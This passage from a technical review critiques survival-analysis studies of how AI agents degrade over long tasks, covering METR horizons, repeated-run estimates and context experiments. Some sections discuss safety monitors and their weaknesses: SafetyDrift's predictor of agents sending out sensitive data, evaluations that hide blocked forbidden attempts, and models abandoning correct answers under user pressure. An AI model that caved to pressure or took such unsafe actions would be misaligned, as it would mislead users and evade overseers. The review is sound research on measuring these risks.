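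Because κ is only a lower limit on k, the shape within a task, it can settle the direction of the hazard only if it is above 1, which would mean the hazard rises. On METR's curve, κ is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and both numbers are published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its κ is almost exactly 1.

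There is good evidence that METR's tasks do differ this much. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More generally, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs had been independent.

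### What a second run of the same task adds

Agreement between runs is the information that the horizon curve leaves out. Zhao's method uses it as follows.

To succeed at a task, an agent must survive the total hazard it faces during that task. If the hazard is constant, one run of a two-hour task carries the same total hazard as two runs of a one-hour task. The chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should therefore equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This is true for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths.

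If the hazard rises during a task, the later minutes add more than the earlier ones, and a task needs to be less than twice as long to double the total. If the hazard falls, the task must be more than twice as long. For a Weibull hazard with shape k, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long:

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With k = 2 the matching task is 1.4 times as long, and with k = 0.5 it is four times as long. On a chart where each unit along the horizontal axis doubles the task length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k, so an analyst can calculate k by measuring the shift.

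GPT-5's results roughly illustrate this. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each task where its results were mixed. A single run then succeeds on 50% of tasks of about this length, while two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time. On a METR curve with κ = 1, a single run has a 42% chance of success on tasks 1.4 times as long. That gives a k of about 2, which means the hazard rises roughly in proportion to elapsed time.

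Agreement between runs is a sign of a rising hazard because large differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve. If the tasks differ a lot and the pooled curve is still fairly steep, something else must be making it steep. In Zhao's model, that can only be a hazard that rises within each task.

Another possible explanation, outside the model, is that long tasks are harder from the start. Zhao can rule this out only under the paper's "prefix assumption", that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard for the agent as a task consisting of that hour alone. If every minute of a two-hour task is instead twice as risky as every minute of a one-hour task, the method will give k = 2 even though the hazard is constant within each task.

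More data of the same kind won't help with this, because benchmark runs record only whether the agent finished each task. As long as success falls with task length, an analyst can fit a single survival curve to the results and treat each short task as the opening of a longer one (the prefix assumption), whatever happened in the early stages of the long tasks. Zhao proves that if the outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no estimator that uses only those outcomes can detect that it is false.

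### Testing the prefix assumption

Zhao therefore built a task where the assumption can be checked. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list, adds the next number in the other, and has to report the result. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, so the first 24 steps have the same correct answers in both. Any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from being part of a longer task.

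The first experiment ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times at each length on each of 100 versions of the problem. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step task, but got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step task, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. It did worse in the longer task on 65 of the 100 versions and better on 17. Three further comparisons on the same model, using two new sets of problems, found gaps of between 9.5 and 14 points.

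The longer version became less accurate than the shorter one late in the steps they shared. In one of the repeats, the two versions were equally accurate over the first six steps and two percentage points apart by step 18. On steps 19 to 24, runs that had been correct so far went wrong 1.8% of the time if the task was about to end and 13.4% of the time if it continued to step 48.

Zhao repeated the test with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Tasks with 24 steps were too easy for it, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. The gap was larger, at 31.5 points. Some of the gap came from 96-step runs that gave no readable answer, which counted as failures. If all of those had been correct, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

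The longer version differs from the shorter one in two ways, since it contains longer lists and asks for more steps. To separate them, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values, and added a sentence to the prompt saying so. A further version with the short lists and the same sentence isolated the effect of the sentence itself. This is how the gap divides:

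| Percentage points of accuracy lost on the shared steps | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for more steps (and removing the sentence) | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists explain essentially all of the loss for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers normally associate with long-context problems. They explain about half of the loss for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B also wrote 1.42 times as much text when the lists were longer, so its loss may come from a longer chain of reasoning rather than a harder lookup. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

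These results don't show that the hazard is constant within a run. Zhao also compared the first and second halves of the same 48-step runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. If the second half of a problem were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the completion rate was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. So the hazard rose during the run on this task, at least for some of the problems. The longer task was also harder in its early steps. An estimate from finished tasks combines these two effects, and in all five of Zhao's comparisons on Qwen3-8B, it gave a higher k than an estimate from within the runs.

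How far this applies to agents is uncertain, because the task is synthetic arithmetic with no tools or files, and Zhao tested only two fairly small open models. But the problem could easily be worse on realistic tasks. A job that takes a person eight hours probably comes with a bigger codebase and longer instructions than a ten-minute job, and the agent has to deal with them from the first step. Whether METR's long tasks start with more material is unknown.

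### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to both of METR's releases, and the results depend heavily on which runs and tasks go in.

The clearest finding is that the 95% interval for k never lay entirely below 1 across several hundred combinations of model and method. METR's runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, even though the curves fitted across tasks had seemed to show this for every model. This result doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

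The evidence for a rising hazard is more limited. Zhao concentrated on the leading models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and on pairs of runs from different batches. Runs that METR launched together might agree because they shared a server fault, and agreement of that sort would look like a rising hazard. With this precaution, the interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five that had enough data in the newer one. Converted from Zhao's estimates of 1/k, the figures for those five newer cases are:

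| Model (Time Horizon 1.1) | κ, fitted across tasks | k, from repeated runs | 95% interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.04 to 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.95 to 3.6 |

The middle two columns come from the same benchmark but support opposite conclusions. Taken alone, the κ of 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the risk of failure falls during a task. The k of 1.8 suggests that it rises, unless long tasks are harder from the beginning.

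The intervals are wide, and Zhao did not adjust them for the number of models tested. The models' results are also not independent, because they all attempted much the same tasks, and any quirk in those tasks would affect every model's results.

A more serious difficulty is that the rising hazard may come from errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timing, and used all pairs of runs, the intervals for three of the five leading models in the older release still lay above 1. In the newer release none of the ten did, compared with nine when all the tasks were included. But this restriction also removes most of the long tasks, since people had timed only 5 of the newer release's 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks left, the method has little chance of detecting a hazard that rises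 over several hours. Using only the tasks with estimated times did not produce a clear result for any model either, which would be surprising if errors in the estimates were the whole explanation. Zhao considers both measurement error and the changed mix of tasks, and does not settle on either.

Random error in the human times would tend to hide a rising hazard, because it blurs the relation between length and success. Systematic error is more worrying. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changed METR's doubling times, but that a systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post also suggested, but could not test, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks misleadingly short. That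 would compress the long end of the scale and make success appear to drop faster with length, so Zhao's method would then give a higher k.

A single shape number may also not be enough to describe these data. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth form. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pooled hazard per human-minute falls close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises. A Weibull curve can't fit this pattern because its hazard can't fall and then rise, so both κ and k partly reflect how many tasks of each length METR included.

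Zhao mentions another study that reached a similar conclusion, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, which was under anonymous review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 when Zhao's paper appeared. It also uses METR's repeated runs, but it models the differences between tasks more flexibly and finds shapes above 1 after correcting for them. Zhao's result is therefore less likely to depend on one particular estimator. The anonymous study gives no further support for the prefix assumption, because it needs an equivalent assumption and acknowledges that data of this kind can't check it.

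The argument for a falling hazard is now much weaker. The argument for a rising hazard is suggestive, but it depends on an assumption that did not hold in the one place where Zhao tested it. When the assumption fails in this way, the hazard appears to rise faster than it does.

A benchmark could resolve this without many more runs if it recorded whether each run was still on course at a fixed checkpoint and included short and long tasks that begin in comparable ways. It would not have to run the same problem at both lengths. Zhao randomly assigned half of the arithmetic problems to each length, compared the two groups at step 24, and detected the difference in all 200 random splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another. METR's tasks each come in a single length, and the outcome data in these re-analyses show only how each run ended.

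## Survival models fitted to turn-by-turn records

A few studies have recorded the turn or step at which each failure occurred. Analysts can use these records to estimate the hazard at each turn, whereas the METR re-analyses had to infer it by comparing short tasks with long ones. However, the conversations and runs are short, and in some studies it is doubtful whether the recorded event counts as degradation.

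### Holding on to a correct answer

Li and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, a script challenged the answer up to eight times. It used eight templates, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an insult, and two of them suggested a specific wrong answer. The study counted the model's first wrong answer as the event and treated conversations that stayed correct through all eight rounds as censored. The data contained 36,951 turns, and the researchers held back a fifth of the conversations to test their survival models.

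One of the two measures used to score the models was the concordance index. It is calculated from pairs of conversations in which one failed before the other, and is the share of pairs where the model assigned the higher risk to the earlier failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best accelerated-failure-time models reached 0.874 and the two Cox models 0.861 and 0.868, so they performed about equally well on this measure.

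The Brier score measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the forecast is the predicted chance of surviving to a given round and the outcome is 1 for survival and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The integrated Brier score, which is the average over the eight rounds, was about 0.18 for the accelerated-failure-time models and 0.34 for the Cox models. The Cox models ranked conversations well, but their probabilities were badly wrong, and from the third round onwards they scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

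The other models also look less impressive round by round. In rounds 3 and 4 the Weibull model scored 0.255 and 0.267, also slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Its good average comes largely from the last rounds, and by round 8 its score was 0.027. The log-normal model scored 0.000 in that round, which would require almost perfect knowledge of which conversations survived. A genuine forecast is unlikely to be that accurate, so either the covariates contained information about how each conversation ended, or there was an error in scoring the final round.

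### Does accumulated change protect a model?

Li and colleagues also measured how much the user's messages changed during a conversation. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance between consecutive messages. A large jump was associated with a higher hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o in the Cox model. But a higher running total of these changes appeared to be protective, lengthening survival times in the accelerated-failure-time models by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the language model. The researchers concluded that language models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually.

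The question stayed the same throughout, and the distances were between stock challenges such as "Are you sure?" and "That is a stupid response!", so this finding is not about changes of topic. The regressions had no covariate for which template the script was using, so a large jump may only reflect a switch to a more persuasive challenge.

The protective effect has a duller explanation. If d(s) is the change between messages s − 1 and s, the running total at round t is

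C(t) = d(2) + d(3) + … + d(t)

This total grows with every round survived. If every change is 0.5, a conversation that fails in round 2 has a total of 0.5, and one that lasts all eight rounds has a total of 3.5. A regression with the final total as a covariate would therefore show that high totals go with long survival, even if the wording of the challenges had no effect on survival.

Whether this happened depends on how Li and colleagues computed the totals. Their accelerated-failure-time models used one summary per conversation, but they don't specify in the methods section or the appendices which turns it covered. A summary of the first two rounds, applied only to conversations that got past them, would avoid the problem. A summary that ran to the end of each conversation would make the finding worthless. It would also inflate the models' accuracy, because it would partly reveal how long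 the conversation had lasted. The implausible scores in round 8 are a reason to suspect that the summary ran to the end.

The Cox models also made accumulated change look protective. This needs a different explanation, because a Cox model with time-varying covariates compares conversations that have reached the same round. Frailty could still produce the effect. Suppose half of all conversations are sturdy and half are fragile. A harsh challenge makes 10% of the sturdy ones and 60% of the fragile ones fail, while a mild challenge makes 5% and 20% fail. If every surviving conversation then gets a harsh challenge, 33% of those that began with a mild one will fail, compared with 25% of those that began with a harsh one. This difference arises without any conversation adapting, because the harsh first challenge removed more of the fragile ones.

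Li and colleagues also report a conflicting result. Their high-risk group, which they describe as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change, had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. That description may be an error, because the figures differ between survival models, as they would if the groups were based on predicted risk. Either way, an operator shouldn't treat a long and varied conversation as a sign that the model has become more reliable.

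### Early-warning monitors

A fitted survival curve can be turned into an alarm. After each turn, Li and colleagues' monitor calculates the chance of failure within the next two turns, given survival so far:

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

It raises an alert when this chance passes a threshold. In a retrospective test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median notice of two turns. It also raised alerts in 19% of the 52 that never failed. A simpler alarm based only on changes in the user's wording did worse, with alerts before 62% of the failures and in 32% of the conversations that never failed. The researchers do not explain why they tested only 140 conversations, when a fifth of their data should have contained at least 800. The doubt about the summaries also matters here, because a live monitor can't use totals from turns that haven't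 happened yet.

A much larger share of alerts would be false where failure is rare. If 50 of 1,000 conversations failed, the same alarm would catch 38 of them but also go off in about 180 of the others, so only about one alert in six would be correct.

The hazard seems to have risen over the eight rounds of the 140 conversations. Failures came in round 5.7 on average, whereas a constant hazard that left the same share of survivors would put the average at 3.9. Mixing easy and hard questions can't explain the rise, because a mixture pushes the pooled hazard down, but the later challenges may have been harsher.

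In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that predicts unsafe actions rather than wrong answers. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and coding tasks. At each step, software assigned a risk level based on the sensitivity of the data the agent had read, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The highest level, "violated", meant that the agent had taken an irreversible network action after reading sensitive data. The monitor uses the observed moves between levels to estimate the chance of a violation within a set number of steps. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs.

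Those are good numbers, but knowing the type of task is enough to match them:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

An alarm that went off at the start of every run in the first two rows would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). So the test gives little evidence that the monitor can tell a run that is going wrong from a safe run of the same type.

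The label may also overcount violations. The software checks whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. When the task is to email someone a summary, the software could label an agent's correct work as a violation.

Frailty also affects these data. Across all tasks, the chance of a violation at the next step was 13% from the "mild" risk level and 7% from "critical". Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the mix of tasks, since the mild level occurred disproportionately in communication tasks. Within each type of task, the chance of a violation rose with the risk level.

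### Agents that eat the marshmallow

Bogdanov and colleagues used far more runs, but the event in their 20-step marshmallow game is harder to interpret. The event is a "claim", in which the agent eats its one marshmallow instead of waiting for two. They varied the role the prompt gave the agent, whether it saw what other agents were doing, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

The assigned role had the largest effect in the discrete-time hazard model. Compared with telling an agent it was an adult, telling it that it was a child multiplied its odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65, and telling it that it was a senior multiplied them by 5.6. Agents with a neutral attitude to marshmallows had about a quarter of the odds of those told to crave them. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no measurable difference. Without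 assigned roles, nearly every agent waited to the end.

This makes it doubtful that a claim is a failure. The rules explicitly allowed the agent to eat its marshmallow at any time, and it had not promised to wait. Taking one marshmallow instead of two may be a poor choice, but an agent that has just been told it is a child who craves marshmallows is arguably following its prompt. Many of the claims also came too early to result from degradation. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step and 17.6% in total, so the average hazard after the first step was only 0.7% per step.

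The models differed in ways that the pooled figures don't show and that are more relevant to collapse. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed nearly flat, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked early and rose again over the last six steps. The late rise could reflect deterioration, but the prompt included the number of minutes elapsed, so the agents could also have been responding to the clock. Hiding the clock or changing the length of the game could separate the two explanations.

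Bogdanov and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent's written reasoning for contradictions, which became more common in later claims. Even among the latest claims, however, they found contradictions in only 2.8%, and they checked only the reasoning immediately before each claim. As it stands, this monitoring would miss nearly every claim and give no advance warning of the few it caught.

### A proposal to predict remaining reliable life

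*ADE-PRF* (Dexing Liu, 2026), a preprint from a Shanghai software company, proposes using survival models to estimate how much longer an agent will run reliably. The system combines 20 signals, such as response times and the success of tool calls, into a health score out of 100. A Cox model then converts the score into a "remaining reliable operating time". The preprint includes survival curves in which agents with higher scores last longer, but the caption labels the curves a hypothesis, and they are not based on measurements.

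The trial behind the proposal could hardly have supplied such measurements, because its six groups of agents had only two severe drops in the score over 15 days. Both drops began in the same minute, and Dexing Liu attributes them to a fault in shared infrastructure. In a survival analysis they count as little more than one event, which is far too few to estimate the separate effects of several signals.

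The trial tested forecasts of the health score eight hours ahead. The best method was wrong by 1.228 points on average, compared with 1.229 for assuming that the score would stay the same. It predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but according to the preprint the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have been equally accurate.

### Longer runs, safety events and missing records

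Li et al. and Bogdanov et al. show that researchers can collect exact failure times in large numbers and treat unfinished runs as censored. They don't provide evidence about long-running agents, because eight challenges or twenty short decisions are too few to fill a modern context window, let alone trigger repeated compaction. The language models they tested are also well behind current ones, so the estimated hazards may be out of date even for short conversations.

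Survival curves for safety events also come from short conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) defines failure as the first turn at which a reply's safety score falls below a threshold, and censors conversations that are still safe after ten turns. It compares small models (3 and 7 billion parameters) before and after safety training. Before this training, fewer than half of the conversations in some sets stayed safe to the end. The trained models stayed safe for longer.

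Other safety researchers record when failures happen but leave out the runs that stayed safe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examines 170 unsafe runs by 12 models and finds that the first unsafe act came within two turns in 93 of them. This alone doesn't show that the hazard is highest at the start, because the hazard also depends on how many runs stayed safe. Those 93 early failures would be about 9% of all runs if there were 1,000 in total, but about 47% if there were 200.

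Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, checked 102 evaluations of agent safety for the information that a survival analysis needs. Only 26 had released step-by-step records, even in part, and none recorded everything needed to estimate the hazards of finishing the task, stopping safely and going out of bounds. One common gap concerns actions that the software blocks. Bouke splits the hazard of going out of bounds into two factors:

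hazard = chance that the agent attempts a forbidden action × chance that the environment lets it through

Only 11 of the evaluations scored blocked attempts separately. In the rest, tight permissions would keep the measured hazard at zero even if an agent attempted more and more forbidden actions as a run went on.

Another 79 evaluations did not separate runs that had used up their budget from runs that had failed. This can make failures look like a sudden collapse. If an agent has a constant 1% hazard per step and a budget of 50 steps, about 60% of its runs will still be going when the budget runs out. Counting those runs as failures makes the hazard seem to jump from 1% to 100% at the final step.

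## Experiments on longer runs and fuller contexts

A longer run has more steps, more text in the context window, and more of the model's own mistakes recorded in that text. These three usually increase together, so researchers have tried to separate their effects by controlling what the model sees. Their experiments measure only task performance. Most of the models tested are well behind today's best, so the comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the success rates.

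### Planting errors in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and report the running total. Most of the seven models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

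The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't cause later turns to be marked wrong, so the decline must have had another cause.

Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of those would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The number of turns was the same in each case, so the errors must have caused the extra loss. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely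 continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

Larger models overcame the length effect but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were all correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in those turns rose.

This comes close to the test proposed earlier for the contamination model of collapse. It also avoids the frailty problem, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors. But they scattered errors through the whole history, so the result doesn't show how much harm a single error does.

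Self-conditioning can't raise the risk of a run's first error, because until then the history contains no errors to imitate. If one error ruins the task, only the length effect matters. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that can continue after an error, since it makes the next error more likely. Such a run could go well for a long time and then deteriorate quickly.

Reasoning models, which reason privately at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained the models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text, and because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers,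 so they may have been ignoring the bad history.

Gemma 3 models made more errors after a flawed history even when the prompt asked them to think step by step. Telling them to recheck their earlier totals on every turn helped at first, but the rechecking filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without the rechecking.

It is hard to say how much this matters for current agents. Many now run on reasoning models, but the evidence that reasoning removes the effect comes from one model family doing sums. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). Nobody had altered the history in these runs, so a task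 that was hard throughout could have produced the same repeated mistakes.

The results also become outdated quickly. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six, while GPT-5 could add 2,176.

### Counting steps

Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* varied the number of steps from 2 to 32 and recorded 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of the four tasks, the agent receives a stream of instructions and must keep several account balances up to date, track one variable through a series of reassignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. The models are all old, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3 and including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

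As mentioned earlier, a constant hazard gave the best fit in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some number of steps and then dropped. The tool-calling task, which most resembles an agent's work, often looks more like a drop. If the hazard were constant, success at 16 steps would be the square of success at 8:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps if the hazard were constant |
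|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

GPT-4o-mini's drop comes earlier, between 4 and 8 steps. Every figure in this part of the study is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per figure, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. Still, frailty can't explain falls as steep as the first two, because it would have slowed the decline. Either the hazard rises along the chain or longer chains are harder from the start, as longer problems were in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

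Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the longer runs to 0.44 in the last third. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures appear to include runs that have already made a mistake, which a hazard leaves out. An account balance that goes wrong at step 5 will usually still be wrong at step 25. If an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, its average accuracy over a 30-step run will fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last, even though the hazard never changes. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by marking each addition separately.

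The study's forecast for real workloads has a similar fault. Citing the constant-hazard law, Mittal projects success from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, both at the lengths of several well-known benchmarks and at 100 steps. But under that law, a reliability of 0.61 gives a success rate of about 2% over eight steps (0.61⁸), while Mittal reports 42%.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to the power of the number of steps | A mixture averaging 0.61 |
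|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 41% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 36% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 33% |
| 30 | 30% | 0.00004% | 29% |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero | 24% |

The last column gives a probable explanation. It assumes that 24% of the combinations of model and task never fail, 25% get each step right 95% of the time, and the remaining 51% do so 26% of the time. Their average reliability per step is 0.61, and their average success rate is within one percentage point of Mittal's figure at every length. So the projection looks like an average over different kinds of combination, and frailty explains why it hardly falls between 30 and 100 steps. An operator who applied the projected 24% success rate at 100 steps to a particular agent would probably be too optimistic or too pessimistic, since hardly any combination in this mixture has a rate near that.

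### Why trimming helped in one study and hurt in the other

Sinha and colleagues found that their adding task went better when the model saw only the most recent turns. With Gemma 3 12B, the smaller this sliding window was, the longer the model kept its accuracy. Mittal found the opposite. When the software showed the agent only the recent history and a carried-forward state, success fell faster with each doubling of the number of steps:

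| What the agent saw | Change in log-odds of success per doubling | Fall in the odds from 2 to 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, one instruction per turn | −0.44 | 5.8-fold |
| Recent history and carried-forward state | −0.69 | 16-fold |
| All the instructions in one turn | −0.40 | 5.0-fold |

The two studies disagree because trimming removes both old mistakes and information that the model may still need. In the adding task, the next answer depends only on the latest total and the new word, so the older turns can only do harm. Mittal's account task requires several balances, and the final question may be about an account that the agent last touched twenty turns ago. If the carried-forward state has that balance wrong, the agent can no longer recalculate it from the original instructions. Mittal also notes that trimming removes the agent's record of its own reasoning.

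Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and context length doesn't. The experiment can't rule out context length, because the shorter context also contained less information. A fair test would shorten the context without removing anything the task needs. The contexts were also short by current standards, since 32 short instructions would take up very little of a modern context window.

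In the experiment in the table's third row, putting all the instructions into one turn lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same, so the back-and-forth of a conversation does not seem to cause the decline. Sinha and colleagues also divided a fixed number of additions into different numbers of turns and found no pattern that held across models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with a moderate number of moderately long ones.

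Trimming a long context can work well if it keeps the necessary information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a small Mistral model copy out the relevant part of a long prompt and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On school mathematics problems inside 26,250 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method requires the model to identify what is relevant, which is easy when the question comes with the text but much harder when an agent compacts its history halfway through a job.

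### Longer jobs in different kinds of work

*Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, uses more realistic tasks than the artificial ones described so far. It covers 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks. The tasks span three kinds of work and four ranges of length, from under five minutes to over two hours of human working time. Each task has three to six weighted parts, and the "graceful degradation score" is the total weight of the parts that the agent completed correctly. An agent that finishes most of a long task therefore gets most of the credit, whereas a pass/fail score would give it none.

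| Kind of work | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software engineering but barely changed in document processing, probably because human time is a poor guide to how much work an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent reads quickly, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This fits the idea that the number of dependent steps matters more than duration. It also means that a hazard per human-minute estimated on one kind of work, such as those fitted to METR's data, should not be applied to another.

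The averages combine models with very different results. On programming tasks longer than half an hour, Kimi K2.5 passed 82.3% and Llama 3.3 70B passed 12.1%. Much of the fall in the table therefore comes from weaker models that could do only the short tasks.

As further evidence that agents persist in their errors, Khanal and colleagues cite the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, it rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But failures at the first part suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning, before there were many errors to build on, which would violate the prefix assumption. Limits on the runs may also have contributed to the decline. The harness stopped a run after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens, and the researchers estimated that a correct solution to the longest tasks might take 60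 steps.

Another of their measures, the "variance amplification factor", divides the variance in pass rates across the longer tasks by the variance across the shorter ones. It was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four best models and at most 1.26 for the rest, and Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of capability. But the factor mostly follows from the pass rates, because the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, and this is largest when p is one half. MiniMax M2.5's drop from passing 93.9% of the shorter tasks to 83.2% of the longer ones would by itself multiply the variance by 2.4, compared with the reported factor of 2.6.

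The study also compared a plain harness with one that let the agent write notes to itself and showed it all the notes on every turn. The notes never clearly helped on the longer tasks, and they lowered the scores of six models, Kimi K2.5's by 0.14. They may have done so because writing notes takes up steps and rereading them takes up context, or because the notes repeated the agent's mistakes back to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

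### Measuring meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect the moment at which an agent stops making coherent progress, which they call a meltdown. They give repeating the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations and inventing tool results as examples. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spread its calls over different tools:

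H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. The detector reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

On the longest tasks, it reported meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, typically around step 17, and in 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically around step 24. The other eight models melted down in 4% of runs or fewer at every task length. Yet DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also scored highest on the longest tasks. The researchers suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which they sometimes lose control of.

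A simpler explanation is that the detector doesn't measure meltdowns. The entropy of five calls depends only on how many went to each tool:

| The last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
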